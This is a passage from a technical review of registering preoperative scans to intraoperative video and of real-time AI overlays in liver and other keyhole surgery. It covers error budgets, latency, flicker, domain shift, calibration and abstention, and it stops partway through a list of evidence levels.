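A tumour three centimetres inside the liver does not show on the surface, so a program that reads the endoscope's video cannot mark it. A CT or MRI scan taken before the operation shows the tumour and the vessels and bile ducts around it. The scan is especially useful in keyhole liver surgery, where the surgeon can hardly feel for a lump through long instruments. *Landmark-Free and Scale-Blind Multi-View Registration of Preoperative Liver Models to Intraoperative Surfaces* (Feng, Loza-Galindo and colleagues, 2026) describes the liver in the endoscope's view as opaque and without texture. Injuring a hidden vessel can cause bleeding or cut off the blood supply to the part of the liver that remains (Liu, Güttner and colleagues, 2025, *PIVOTS*).

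Surgeons usually find such tumours with an ultrasound probe. Ultrasound shows the tissue as it currently lies, but usually only one slice at a time. An overlay made from the scan would show the tumour and the vessels together, in three dimensions, on the video the surgeon is already watching. To draw the overlay, software has to work out where each point of the scan now lies in the patient. This step, called registration, is much easier for bone than for soft tissue.

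### One rotation and one translation

Rigid registration assumes that the anatomy has kept its shape since the scan, so the software only has to turn the scan and shift it. A point *p* in the scan then lands at

*q* = *Rp* + *t*

where *R* is a rotation and *t* a translation. To find them, someone picks several landmarks in the scan and points to the same landmarks on the patient. The software looks for the *R* and *t* that minimise the sum of the squared distances between the pairs:

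Σ |*Rpᵢ* + *t* − *qᵢ*|²

The software can solve this directly. It moves both sets of points so that their centres coincide, computes the rotation that brings the pairs closest together, and then computes the translation. Three landmarks are enough if they do not lie on one line, and extra ones average out pointing errors. If nobody has paired the points, the software can pair each one with the nearest point on the other surface, solve for the alignment, and repeat with the new nearest points. Liu and colleagues note that methods of this kind often settle on a wrong alignment when they start from a poor one.

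Rigid registration suits bone because bone keeps its shape. Three numbers for rotation and three for translation are enough to locate every point in a skull, so matching a few landmarks on the surface also locates a nerve canal deep inside.

*Speak, Segment, Track, Navigate* (Mao, Creighton and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this property in operations at the base of the skull. The system needs only the operating microscope's video, whereas conventional navigation needs an external camera that follows markers on the instruments. The surgeon gives spoken commands and points the tip of the drill at four landmarks. The software calculates the camera position from which the same landmarks in the scan would appear where the surgeon pointed. It then draws structures such as the facial nerve over the bone and makes the deeper ones fainter. To follow the drill, it combines the drill's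 outline in the video, its known shape and the depth of the registered bone.

The system took less than two minutes to set up. In three ex vivo trials, its estimate of the drill tip's position differed from a commercial optical tracker's by 2.3 mm on average. The difference was 16.5 mm when the software instead relied on a neural network's estimate of depth. Because the system and the tracker shared one registration, the 2.3 mm measures only how well the system follows the drill and doesn't test the alignment of the scan. Mao and colleagues report a registration error of 0.37 mm, but that is the distance between the scan's landmarks and the points the user picked in the picture. It doesn't measure how far the facial nerve is from where the overlay shows it.

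### Following a change of shape

Patients generally have their liver scan weeks before surgery, according to *Landmark-Free Preoperative-to-Intraoperative Registration in Laparoscopic Liver Resection* (2025). During the operation, the surgical team pumps gas into the abdomen to make room, and the gas presses on the liver. The liver also moves with every breath and heartbeat, and a ligament holds the left lobe while instruments push and pull elsewhere. Heiselman, Collins and colleagues write in *The Image-to-Physical Liver Registration Sparse Data Challenge* (2024) that the resulting deformation often reaches several centimetres. Rotating and shifting the scan as a whole cannot match it to the deformed liver, so deformable registration lets each point of the scan move by a different amount.

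The software first needs the shape of the visible surface. An endoscope with two lenses can measure it, because a spot on the tissue appears in a slightly different place in each picture:

depth = *b* × *f* / *d*

Here *b* is the distance between the lenses, *f* the focal length in pixels and *d* the shift of the spot between the two pictures. With lenses 4 mm apart, a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a shift of 50 pixels, the tissue is 80 mm away. Misjudging the shift by one pixel changes the calculated distance by about 1.6 mm. At twice the distance, the same mistake changes it by more than 6 mm.

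With a single-lens endoscope, a neural network has to estimate depth from appearance, and a small liver close to the camera can look just like a large one further away. Feng and colleagues compared seven networks on endoscope images with known depth. After they corrected each network's scale and offset against the true depth, the best network had an average error of 5.8%, or roughly 6 mm at a distance of 10 cm. This correction isn't possible during an operation, because the true depth is unknown. Networks designed to give real distances without it had an average error of at least five times the true depth. Feng and colleagues therefore built a program, SimCompose, that estimates the liver's scale as well as its rotation and translation.

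The software next removes everything that is not liver from the measured surface and finds the part of the scan that it matches, usually starting with a rigid fit. It then has to infer how the hidden interior moved. One way is to use a mechanical model, which divides the liver into small blocks that stretch and squeeze like tissue. The program typically searches for the displacement *u* that minimises

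surface mismatch(*u*) + *λ* × strain energy(*u*)

The first term shrinks as the model's surface approaches the measured one, and the second grows as the model stretches and bends. The constant *λ* sets their relative weight. The equations of elasticity then determine where each block inside the liver goes.

Liu and colleagues trained a neural network, PIVOTS, on 193,563 simulated deformations of random organ-like shapes. It aligns scans with moving tissue without solving the mechanical equations for each patient. It takes about 0.23 seconds for a liver, while the mechanical models they tested often took more than half a minute.

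### Why the surface does not settle the interior

The liver's surface can look the same on camera even when a tumour inside it is in a different place. Suppose the visible front of the liver has moved 10 mm towards the patient's back. If the whole organ slid backwards, a tumour halfway through it also moved 10 mm. If the back of the liver stayed where it was and the tissue compressed evenly, the tumour moved only 5 mm.

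Choosing between the two requires knowing what holds the liver in place and what presses on its hidden side, but nobody measures these forces during an operation. It also requires knowing the stiffness of the patient's liver, which the surgeon does not know beforehand. Liu and colleagues give values below 2.5 kilopascals for healthy liver and up to 16 for diseased liver. The software uses the strain energy term to select the arrangement that deforms the tissue least, which is a sensible guess based on the model rather than on measurements of the patient.

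Even the position of the visible patch can be uncertain, because much of the liver is smooth and nearly symmetrical, so a small patch may fit the scan in several places. SimCompose produces several candidate alignments, some rotated by 180 degrees, and chooses the one whose surface fits best. A single flat image also leaves the liver's shape uncertain. Cui, Pei and colleagues (2026) note in *Preoperative-to-intraoperative Liver Registration for Laparoscopic Surgery via Latent-Grounded Correspondence Constraints* that quite different three-dimensional deformations can produce almost the same image.

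### An error budget

What matters to the surgeon is the target registration error, the distance between the true position of a target, such as the centre of a tumour, and the position that the registration gives it:

TRE = |*x*(true) − *x*(estimated)|

A good fit at the surface does not guarantee a small target error, since the target lies inside. Several sources contribute to it, and if they are independent, their squares add. Take typical errors of 1 mm from the scan, 3 mm from matching the surface, 5 mm from the estimate of deformation and 1 mm from tracking:

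√(1² + 3² + 5² + 1²) = √36 = 6 mm

Deformation accounts for 25 of the 36 mm² under the square root. A perfect scan and perfect tracking would reduce the total error only from 6 mm to 5.8 mm, but halving the deformation error would reduce it to about 4.2 mm. Assuming that the errors are independent is optimistic, because errors in the surface match carry over into the mechanical model. If all four errors pointed the same way, they would add up to 10 mm. Any delay in the display adds more error while the tissue is moving.

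The surgeon has to compare the total error with the margin, the layer of healthy tissue removed with the tumour. *Computer-assisted intraoperative 3D-navigation for liver surgery* reports a randomised pilot trial with a planned margin of 10 mm on all sides. If errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, a typical error of 6 mm puts the overlay more than 10 mm off in about 4% of patients. A surgeon who followed the overlay exactly would cut into the tumour in those patients. With a planned margin of 5 mm, this would happen in more than half of patients.

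### Errors in phantoms, volunteers and patients

Measuring a target error requires knowing where the target is. Heiselman and colleagues cast a silicone liver from a patient's scan and embedded 159 steel beads in it as targets. They pushed pads under the liver to bend it into four shapes and located the beads by CT in each one. The competing programs received only 20% to 44% of the surface, in patterns that surgeons had recorded during real operations. Combining 28 such patterns with the four shapes gave 112 tests.

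The best mechanical models had mean errors of 3.1 and 3.3 mm, and the two neural networks 4.3 and 7.6 mm. An automatic rigid method had an error of 7.7 mm. The best possible rigid alignment, calculated from the true positions of the beads, had an error of 3.8 mm, and only one mechanical model improved on it by a statistically significant amount. A better rigid fit could therefore have achieved most of the gain over the automatic method, at least for this phantom.

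Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking on another phantom, where PIVOTS had an error of 6.0 mm and the two mechanical models had errors of 9.0 and 10.0 mm. Each team's method came first in its own comparison, so the rankings may partly reflect who adjusted the programs and on what data. The two phantoms also differed in shape and in how the researchers deformed them.

Liu and colleagues also scanned seven healthy volunteers by MRI, breathing in and out, lying on their front and on their back, on two different days. The targets were forks in the liver's vessels, which were 25.8 mm out of place on average before registration. PIVOTS reduced this to 6.4 mm, close to the total in the error budget. Two people marking the same forks differed by 2.8 mm on average, so part of the remaining error may come from the reference positions.

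The result depended heavily on how much of the liver was visible:

| Share of the surface visible | Mean error in volunteers |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 19.9 mm |
| 10–20% | 10.3 mm |
| 20–30% | 7.0 mm |
| 30–40% | 6.0 mm |

Errors are probably larger in surgery than in these tests. A surgeon working close to the liver, with instruments and other organs in the way, may well see less than a fifth of it. The volunteers had no gas in the abdomen and nobody was pulling on their livers, and the test surfaces came from the MRI scans, not from an endoscope. The authors expect their method to work on other soft organs, such as the prostate and lungs, but tested it only on livers.

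For patients, the available figures measure something other than target error, because nobody knows exactly where the interior of the liver lies during the operation:

| Patient data | What the researchers assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six operations (Liu and colleagues) | Fit, judged by eye | No figure |
| Five patients, 92 frames (Feng and colleagues) | Distance between the aligned surfaces | Less than a third of that of earlier neural networks |
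| One patient (Cui and colleagues) | Position and direction of the camera relative to the liver | 42 mm and 46 degrees off |

Cui and colleagues used P2ILF, a public set of pictures made for a 2022 challenge in which teams competed to align liver scans with single video frames. They had 167 pictures from nine patients, trained their program on eight patients and tested it on the ninth. Their method was the best of the nine they compared. Errors in the camera's position and direction can partly cancel out, so a 42 mm error in position does not necessarily mean that a tumour is drawn 42 mm from its true place. But with an error that large in the camera's position, the software cannot reliably place a tumour under the surface.

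### Keeping the overlay in place

The liver keeps moving after registration, so the overlay has to move with it. Tissue tracking does this by following points on the surface from one frame to the next. *Point Tracking in Surgery* (Schmidt, Karaoglu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 challenge that compared tracking programs. To check the programs' answers, the organisers tattooed small points on tissue with the dye indocyanine green and photographed them in infrared at the start and end of each clip. They gave the programs the starting positions and the ordinary video in between. The 32 clips came from live pigs and from ex vivo tissue.

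Two teams entered the three-dimensional part of the contest. The better team's program placed 51.5% of the points within 4 mm of their true final position, and the other team's placed 38.0%. Assuming that nothing had moved gave 40.5%. Tracking on the flat picture went better, although none of the seven teams beat MFT, an existing program that the organisers had supplied for comparison.

Tracking is difficult partly because small errors accumulate. A program that only linked each frame to the next placed 9% of points within four pixels of their correct positions, fewer than the 18% placed by assuming no movement. MFT also compares each frame with several earlier ones, which probably limits this build-up of error, and it placed 48%. The clips averaged 7.7 seconds, whereas the median operation in the randomised liver trial lasted about three hours.

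Cutting is harder for software to follow than movement. As the surgeon divides the liver, the two sides separate and expose surfaces that are not in the scan. A mechanical model of an intact liver no longer describes the organ, and the software would need the path and depth of the cut. It may also lose tracked points when the surgeon removes the tissue they are on.

### A randomised pilot in liver surgery

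The pilot trial tested a navigation system called CAS-One Liver in keyhole and open operations. Registration only required the team to match four landmarks on the surface of the liver. An infrared camera followed markers on the cutting instrument, and a screen showed a virtual copy of the instrument moving through the 3D model.

The researchers randomised individual resections, so a patient with two tumours could have one removed with navigation and the other without. They analysed 20 resections in 16 patients. Two experienced liver surgeons did all the operations. The trial excluded repeat operations and tumours in the two segments at the upper back of the liver, because reaching these segments means moving the liver so much that navigation becomes less accurate. It also excluded resections that follow the liver's anatomical divisions, where the researchers expected navigation to help less.

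The main outcome was the ratio between the planned and the actual volume of tissue removed. The median was 0.94 with navigation and 1.11 without, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.305). Surgeons removed every tumour with clear margins in both groups. The units for margin width are inconsistent across the published tables, so readers can't tell from them whether margins were wider with navigation.

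The trial included so few resections that it could only have detected a very large effect. The outcome was also weak, because a surgeon can remove exactly the planned volume from slightly the wrong place. Navigation failed for technical reasons in two of the ten resections assigned to it, and the researchers counted these in the group without navigation. The reported comparison is therefore between eight resections in which the system worked and twelve others, and it leaves out how failures affect a surgeon who had planned to use navigation.

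The surgeons rated the accuracy of navigation as good in three cases, medium in four and poor in one. In their experience, it was most accurate at the surface and less accurate deeper in the liver, which they attributed to the liver's elasticity and its movement during cutting. One would expect this from a rigid alignment based on surface landmarks. The system was therefore least accurate deep in the liver, where the surgeon's view was most limited.

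### An overlay that looks right

Software draws a misplaced tumour with the same sharp edges as a correctly placed one. The surgeon can check whether the outline of the 3D model follows the edge of the liver in the video, but the software has often adjusted the model to fit that edge. The real tumour is hidden under opaque tissue, so the surgeon has nothing on the screen to compare the drawn one with.

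In a comparison by Cui and colleagues, one method aligned the liver only by matching its silhouette to the one in the picture. The silhouettes overlapped with a Dice score of 0.67, the second-best result among the rigid alignments, but the method misjudged the camera's position by 134 mm and its direction by 99 degrees. A surgeon judging overlays by their outlines might have preferred this one to more accurate ones.

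The alignment can be wrong in the same way for parts of the organ that the camera can't see. In one real operation, PIVOTS closely matched the visible surface but also bent the right lobe in its model, and Liu and colleagues saw no clear reason for the bend in the measured surface. The bend may have been correct, but nothing in the video could confirm it.

SimCompose calculates the alignment in several ways and flags the result as unreliable when the candidates differ widely. It needs this warning because, even with several views and a choice of candidates, it met its strict accuracy criteria in only 77% of tests on simulated data. But agreement among the candidates is weaker evidence of accuracy than disagreement is of error, because they all start from the same measured surface, and an error in that surface can move them all in the same direction.

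An ultrasound probe provides a more independent check because it shows where the tumour is now. If the tumour on the ultrasound is a centimetre from the one in the overlay, the surgeon knows that the alignment has failed. Ultrasound can also reveal tumours that the scan missed. Liu and colleagues note that surgical teams often discover small tumours only during the operation, and even a perfectly aligned scan would not show these.

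## What reliable real-time interpretation requires

Researchers mostly test overlays for accuracy on stored frames. A surgeon who relies on an overlay while cutting needs it to meet five conditions:

- Accuracy: the colour covers the right tissue and carries the right name.
- Promptness: the colour reaches the screen before the tissue or the instrument has moved far.
- Steadiness: the colour does not flicker or change while the tissue stays the same.
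- Validity in new settings: the program also works in hospitals and patients unlike those in its training data.
- Warning: the display shows when the program's output is probably wrong.

A program can meet four of these requirements and still be unsafe. Suppose it outlines the cystic duct almost perfectly, within 50 milliseconds (ms), without flicker, and in every hospital that tries it. In a rare patient, a right hepatic duct runs where the cystic duct usually lies. The program colours it as the cystic duct without indicating any uncertainty, and the surgeon cuts it. The program's average scores hardly change because there are so few such patients. A warning would have prevented the injury only if it had appeared before the cut, so a program that warns too late could do the same harm.

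Researchers therefore have to measure the conditions separately. *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge* (Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that did this in part, with separate scores for accuracy, calibration and robustness across hospitals.

A program can analyse images quickly but identify some structures much less accurately than others. De Jong, Jaspers and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, labelled 121,018 frames from 100 videos of 14 kinds of keyhole and robotic operation, and trained a network of the same name. The largest version takes 13 ms to analyse a frame, whatever the frame shows. Its Dice score was 0.94 for instruments and 0.89 for the liver, but 0.35 for arteries, 0.33 for bile ducts and 0.17 for major nerves. The average over the test clips was 0.70, while a second human annotator reached 0.85.

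### Delay between camera and monitor

Live software has to keep up with the camera and show each result soon after the event. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 ms. A program that takes 100 ms to process each frame can still keep up if it works on several frames at once, like an assembly line, but the surgeon sees every result 100 ms late.

A program that can't keep up with the camera has to skip frames. *AI-based single-shot structured-light depth reconstruction for real-time laparoscopic surgical guidance* (2026) describes a network that measures depth from a pattern of light on the tissue and averages 26 frames a second. If it queued every frame from a camera running at 30 frames a second, the queue would grow by four frames a second, and after one minute the display would be eight seconds behind.

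The network is only one source of delay. This is a plausible budget for an overlay on a 30-frame camera and a monitor that refreshes 60 times a second:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The camera collects light for one frame | 33 ms |
| The video processor forms the colour picture | 10 ms |
| The capture card passes the picture to the computer | 17 ms |
| The network analyses the picture (ATLAS, largest version) | 13 ms |
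| The program smooths the outline and draws it | 10 ms |
| The monitor reaches its next refresh | 17 ms |
| Total | 100 ms |

A network twice as fast would reduce the total delay by less than 7 ms. In 100 ms, tissue or an instrument moving at 50 mm per second travels 5 mm. If the program draws its latest outline over the live picture, the colour trails the tissue by that distance. It would completely miss a vessel 3 mm wide, even if the program had outlined the vessel perfectly in every frame. If the program instead holds each frame until its outline is ready, the colour fits, but the surgeon sees the whole operation late, and the moving instrument is already 5 mm beyond its position on the screen. Showing the overlay on a second screen, as EIRL Surgery LC does, at least keeps this delay off the main monitor.

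How much delay is acceptable depends on the movement and on the error the surgeon can tolerate:

acceptable delay = acceptable displacement / speed

If a marker may be at most 1 mm off, the delay can be no more than 200 ms for tissue moving at 5 mm per second and 20 ms at 50 mm per second, which is less than one frame. Published limits are less specific. *Augmenting Real-time Visualization in Minimally Invasive Surgery with Particle Filtering* (2026) cites 100 to 160 ms as acceptable for keyhole video. That range applies to delay in the picture, and the same delay may not be acceptable between a vessel's movement and that of the coloured line marking it.

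The same paper reports 25.9 ms per frame for a program that combines instrument detection, tracking and depth estimation. The program reached this speed by estimating depth only on every fourth frame, because the background tissue usually moves more slowly than the instruments. The depth estimate can therefore be three frames old, or nearly 80 ms at this speed. That delay matters little while an organ lies still but becomes more important when the surgeon lifts it.

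Most published times cover only part of the budget. The depth network's rate of 26 frames a second excludes the time needed to load the images and display the result. *Multimodal Image-based Robotic Assistance and Guidance Environment (MIRAGE)* (2026), which presents a navigation system, measures time from when a frame reaches the computer, by which point 60 of the 100 ms in the budget above have passed. This earlier delay can be hard to measure because, as *MiDAS* (2026) explains, the video signal from a da Vinci robot carries no record of when the camera captured each frame. A hospital can still measure the total delay by pointing the endoscope at a running clock and photographing the clock and the monitor together.

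Nataraj, Sogabe and colleagues (2026), in *TransGHOST*, timed a program that replaces the instruments in video of eye surgery with the tissue behind them. The median time from frame input to output was 51.7 ms, including 13.8 ms to find the instrument and 20.3 ms to align an earlier frame. One frame in twenty took more than 85.5 ms. At 30 frames a second, these slow frames occur more than once a second, so a surgeon would notice them even though the median looks acceptable.

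Software that comments on the operation can tolerate more delay than software that marks a vessel, but delay still limits its uses. *SurgOnAir* (He, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a program that narrates surgery in real time from two frames a second, so an event can be half a second old before the program receives a frame that shows it. In clips where the tool or action changed, the narration named the new one within 1.5 seconds in 68.4% of cases. This may be adequate for teaching, but it is too slow to warn a surgeon in time to stop a cut.

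### Local and remote computing

The program can run on a computer in the operating room or in a distant data centre (the cloud). Remote processing adds the time the signal takes to travel there and back. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip to a data centre 100 km away takes 1 ms and one to a centre 10,000 km away takes 100 ms. *Optical Computation-in-Communication enables low-latency, high-fidelity perception in telesurgery* (2025) proposes to save time over such distances by doing the network's calculations as the signal travels through the optical link. The paper gives 200 ms as the delay at which operations inside blood vessels become dangerous.

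When video is sent to a nearby data centre, compression and network reliability are bigger problems than distance. Uncompressed full HD video at 30 frames a second is about 1.5 gigabits a second. Compressing it takes time and can blur the fine detail needed to recognise a nerve. The delay also varies because shared networks have queues and failures.

A computer in the operating room doesn't depend on the network, but the hospital has to buy and maintain the machine. It may also be slower than the hardware used in published tests. De Jong's group timed ATLAS on an Nvidia H100, and the depth network ran on an A100, both of which are data-centre processors. Nataraj and colleagues used a workstation card, which is closer to what an operating room might have. It makes sense to run overlays locally and analyse recordings on remote computers after surgery, when a delay of minutes does no harm.

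### Flicker, smoothing and hidden tissue

An overlay flickers when the network's score for a structure stays close to the threshold for colouring it. Slight changes in light or camera angle push the score back and forth across the threshold, so the colour turns on and off even though the tissue has not changed.

De Jong and colleagues measured the stability of predicted labels by taking pixels whose true label stayed the same for 12 frames (0.8 seconds at 15 frames a second) and counting how many also kept the same predicted label. The share was 85% for ATLAS and 96% for the second annotator. For arteries it was only 52%, and it fell to 40% over 1.6 seconds.

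A steady label can also be wrong. The hepatic ligaments, which help hold the liver in place, had a Dice score of 0.03, yet 69% of their pixels kept the same label over 0.8 seconds. In a sample bowel operation, ATLAS missed a thin artery and vein in every frame shown. Steady errors like these may be more dangerous than flicker, because a surgeon who sees a label flicker has some reason to doubt it.

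Developers can reduce flicker by combining several frames. For example, the program may colour a pixel only if at least three of the last five frames support the label. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of error, the vote would be wrong less than 1% of the time. However, voting delays the label. When a vessel comes into view, the colour appears only after three frames have shown it, which is two frames later than without voting, or 67 ms at 30 frames a second. With the 100 ms already in the budget, the total delay allows 8 mm of movement at 50 mm per second. Voting also removes fewer errors than the calculation suggests, because errors in neighbouring frames are seldom independent. Blood that makes a vessel unrecognisable in one frame is usually still there in the next four.

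The right amount of smoothing depends on the task. Xiang and colleagues' program confirms the critical view of safety only after its score has stayed above the threshold for three seconds. That delay suits a decision made once before clipping, but would make a vessel marker useless. *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry* (2026) describes a program that smooths its output using the video around each moment. With a recording, the program can use frames from before and after that moment, but in a live operation it has to wait for the later frames or do without them.

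ATLAS avoids the wait by passing a summary of its findings from each frame to the next. When de Jong's group removed this step, the overall steadiness score fell by 0.03 and the Dice score hardly changed. The benefit is small compared with the gap between ATLAS and the human annotator.

Blood, smoke and instruments can hide a structure for longer than smoothing can cover. The program then has to remove the colour, leave it where it was, or estimate where the structure has gone. When an instrument hides tissue, Nataraj's program searches the last 12 frames, about 0.4 seconds, for one in which the tissue was visible. It aligns that frame with the current one and copies the recorded pixels. It uses only recorded pixels, and where it finds no usable ones, it leaves the picture unchanged and marks the gap.

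Copied tissue can still be out of date. If bleeding starts beneath the instrument, the surgeon sees the tissue as it was before. An instrument that stays in one place for more than 0.4 seconds may also leave the program with nothing to copy. Nataraj and colleagues tested the method on recordings of cataract surgery in dogs, where the instruments cover small areas briefly and often. Abdominal surgery would be a harder test because a grasper may hold the same tissue for minutes.

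Software can miss a structure even when a fluorescent marker shows where it is. In *AI-Driven Dual-Layer Surgical Navigation to Prevent Ureteric Injury*, Hussam Eldin, Manikandan and colleagues (2026) placed a fluorescent tube in a model ureter so that software could find it under near-infrared light. The software found the marker in 103 of 105 frames. The two misses occurred in poor light and when something partly covered the marker, and both conditions are much more common in a patient than in a model.

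### New hospitals and unusual patients

Domain shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, can lower the model's accuracy. A hospital that adopts the model may use a different make of camera, its surgeons may hold the gallbladder differently, or its patients may have more advanced disease. Park and colleagues write that most surgical models fail to transfer across such differences.

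A test at the original hospital cannot reveal this. *RobustSurg* (2025) trained networks on one set of gallbladder videos and also tested them on videos from two other centres. On the original set, the ordinary network had a mean IoU of 0.877. Seven alternatives, most of them designed to handle unfamiliar images, scored between 0.825 and 0.883, and only one clearly beat the ordinary network. These results alone would give a developer little reason to prefer a network designed to work at other hospitals.

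Accuracy can fall sharply in a new group of patients. It fell from 80% to just over 60% for the dye-flow program for rectal polyps, and from about 95% to 47% for Hollon's brain tumour network. The patients and some of the tests differed as well as the hospital, so the change of hospital does not explain the whole drop. Surgeons face the same mix of changes when they start using a product.

More encouragingly, ATLAS needed no further training to match a network trained specifically for a public set of gallbladder videos. But the comparison used four test videos and eight broad categories, one of which combined the stomach, small intestine and large bowel. The comparison showed that ATLAS can recognise the general scene in unfamiliar video, which is easier than telling one duct from another.

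Xiang and colleagues left whole camera makers and countries out when they set the threshold for their check, and the limits on false confirmations still held in those groups. This is good evidence that the threshold works on new groups, but weaker evidence that the network does, because it had trained on other videos from the same countries. Even within the one contest, 29% of the training videos showed a sufficient critical view, but only 21% of the test videos did. When a smaller share of views is sufficient, each confirmation is more likely to be wrong, even if the program's error rates stay the same.

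Unusual anatomy is the most important kind of new setting and has the fewest examples. De Jong and colleagues labelled 41 structures and other classes but trained ATLAS on 27. They combined the cystic duct, the common bile duct and the hepatic duct into one class, "bile duct", and counted the oesophagus as background because it appeared in fewer than 500 training frames. These choices are sensible for comparing networks, but a program trained this way cannot distinguish the three ducts, even if it scores highly.

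There is also a minimum number of cases needed to show that errors are rare in a particular group. Xiang and colleagues give the condition

(1 − *α*)ⁿ ≤ *δ*

where *n* is the number of cases, *α* the highest acceptable error rate and *δ* the accepted risk of wrongly declaring the program safe. With *δ* at 10%, a developer needs at least 22 cases to show an error rate below 10%, 45 for 5% and 230 for 1%. These minimums apply even if the program makes no errors at all. If one patient in a hundred has a certain duct variant, finding 230 of them takes about 23,000 operations. A collection of 1,000 videos, the size of the SAGES set, would contain about ten.

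### Confidence and abstention

A program could compensate for weak performance on unusual patients by warning the surgeon when its confidence is low. This requires calibration, which means that the program's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

A program's confidence needs to be well calibrated for different kinds of patients, not only on average. Suppose that a program labels the duct with 90% confidence in each of 1,000 gallbladder operations. It is right in 900 of them, so its calibration looks perfect. But it is right in 855 of 900 routine patients (95%) and only 45 of 100 with severe inflammation (45%). A surgeon operating on a severely inflamed gallbladder would therefore see 90% confidence in a label that is more likely to be wrong than right.

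*Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. One is the image, which may be blurred or show an unclear border, and the other is gaps in what the network has learned. A surgeon can often reduce the first kind by cleaning the lens or exposing more tissue, but neither helps much if the network has never trained on anatomy like the patient's.

Networks can also be more confident when they are wrong than when they are right. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026) tested a network that outlines surgical instruments on images degraded in six ways, including blur, noise, compression and changes in brightness. They measured the probability that the network was more uncertain about a randomly chosen failure than about a randomly chosen correct outline, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probability was 0.84 for changes in contrast,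 but 0.32 for noise and 0.33 for changes in brightness, so in those last two conditions the network was usually more certain of its failures than of its correct outlines.

Pham and colleagues therefore built a separate monitor that also uses the shape of the outline, how the outline has changed since earlier frames, and the quality of the image. It takes about half a millisecond per frame. On kinds of degradation absent from its training data, it scored 0.81 on the same measure, compared with 0.48 for the network's uncertainty alone.

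Turning that score into an alarm proved difficult. A threshold that missed 10% of failures overall missed half of those on mildly degraded images. Setting a separate threshold for each level of degradation brought misses to about 10% at every level, but raised false alarms on mildly degraded images from 12.8% to 58.7%. It also required knowing how much each image had been degraded, which software in an operating room would have to estimate. The test images came from only three operations, and instruments are easier to outline than nerves or ducts. When Pham and colleagues applied the monitor to another network, SAM2, that network's own uncertainty was a better guide to failures than the monitor's score.

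A program with a usable measure of confidence can abstain, or give no answer, when its confidence is low. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes abstention by its coverage, the share of cases in which the program answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers. The two have to be read together. For example, a program might mislabel the duct in 2 of 80 routine gallbladder operations and 6 of 20 with severe inflammation, an overall error rate of 8%. If it abstains whenever there is severe inflammation, its selective risk falls to 2.5%, but its coverage falls to 80%.

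The program still makes the same two errors in routine operations. The figure is lower only because the program abstains in the other 20, where the surgeon is most likely to need help, and not because it has become better at recognising ducts. Abstaining may still be the right choice, because a wrong label can be worse than no label.

The results from Xiang and colleagues show why this loss is hard to avoid. Their stricter threshold kept disputed videos from being confirmed, but it also eliminated most timely confirmations. The network scored a sufficient video higher than a disputed one in only 69% of random pairs. With this much overlap in scores, any threshold that excludes most disputed videos also rejects many sufficient ones. Xiang and colleagues tried other rules for using the scores, but none recovered any of the lost confirmations. Only a network that separates the two groups better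 could do so.

Conformal prediction is one method that offers a statistical guarantee. It gives a set of possible answers, such as "cystic duct or main bile duct", and uses earlier cases to make the set large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the overall rate was almost exactly as intended, but the rate for sets of a given size could be quite different. The guarantee does not apply separately to sets with only one answer, although a surgeon would naturally read a single answer as the most certain.

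The guarantee also weakens when several predictions have to be right together. *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory* (2025) predicted the movement of instruments in brain surgery and found that combining separately valid ranges did not give a valid joint range without a correction. If an overlay marks five structures, each correctly 95% of the time with independent errors, all five are correct only 77% of the time. Every such guarantee also depends on new patients resembling those used to set it, so it is least reliable after a domain shift.

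The program also has to show when it abstains, because the surgeon cannot tell from uncoloured tissue that the program was uncertain. A separate pattern or a message could mark the uncertain area, but it would add another signal to the screen.

### False alarms over an hour

Even a low error rate per frame produces many errors in live video. One hour at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 frames. A program that wrongly flags 0.1% of them would make 108 errors, an average of one every 33 seconds.

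The number of alarms depends on how these frames are distributed. If they were scattered at random, a rule that ignored any flag lasting fewer than three frames would remove almost all of them. If they came in runs of 12, because smoke or glare lasts for a while, the rule would remove none of the nine runs. During an hour with one real danger, the surgeon would see ten alarms, nine of them false. The share of safe frames classified correctly would be 99.9% in both cases, so a test that reports only that share would not distinguish them.

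Pham's monitor is far from this level. At its worst, on moderately degraded images, it raised alarms on 40% of the frames that the network had outlined correctly. If every frame of an operation were that degraded, the surgeon would get about 12 false alarms a second. Smoothing could merge them, but the alarm would then be on most of the time, and people tend to ignore such alarms.

Developers can reduce the load by having the program decide less often. Xiang's check covers the 90 seconds before the first clip, and its false confirmation rate applies to that whole period, however many times the program analyzes the video. Surgeons can easily understand this rate, which is the share of operations with an insufficient view in which the program wrongly confirms the view. But the rate holds only for periods of the length tested. A program that analyzed an hour of video would have more chances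 to make an error, so its developers would have to measure the rate again.

| Condition | Best evidence from 2025 and 2026 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | ATLAS reached a mean Dice score of 0.70 on test videos from nine kinds of operation (de Jong and colleagues) | A second annotator reached 0.85; ATLAS scored 0.33 for bile ducts and did not distinguish between them |
| Promptness | A whole program took 51.7 ms at the median and under 85.5 ms for 95% of frames (Nataraj and colleagues) | The test used recordings of eye surgery in dogs; most published times omit the camera and the monitor |
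| Steadiness | 85% of pixels kept their label over 0.8 seconds when the true label did not change (de Jong and colleagues) | The figure for arteries was 52%, and some steady labels were wrong |
| Validity in new settings | Limits on false confirmations held for camera makers and countries left out when setting the threshold (Xiang and colleagues) | The network had trained on videos from the same countries; rare anatomy needs far larger collections |
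| Warning | A monitor detected failures under unfamiliar image degradation much better than the network's own uncertainty (Pham and colleagues) | It covered instruments only, with false alarms on up to 40% of correct frames |

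## Whether AI guidance changes operations and outcomes

An overlay can be accurate, prompt and steady and still make no difference to the patient, for instance because the surgeon had already seen the ureter it marks. The evidence that AI guidance improves surgery can be pictured as a ladder with four rungs:

1. The model's output matches the experts' labels.
2. Surgeons who see the output recognise structures sooner or more often.
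3. They operate differently, for example by cutting along another line.
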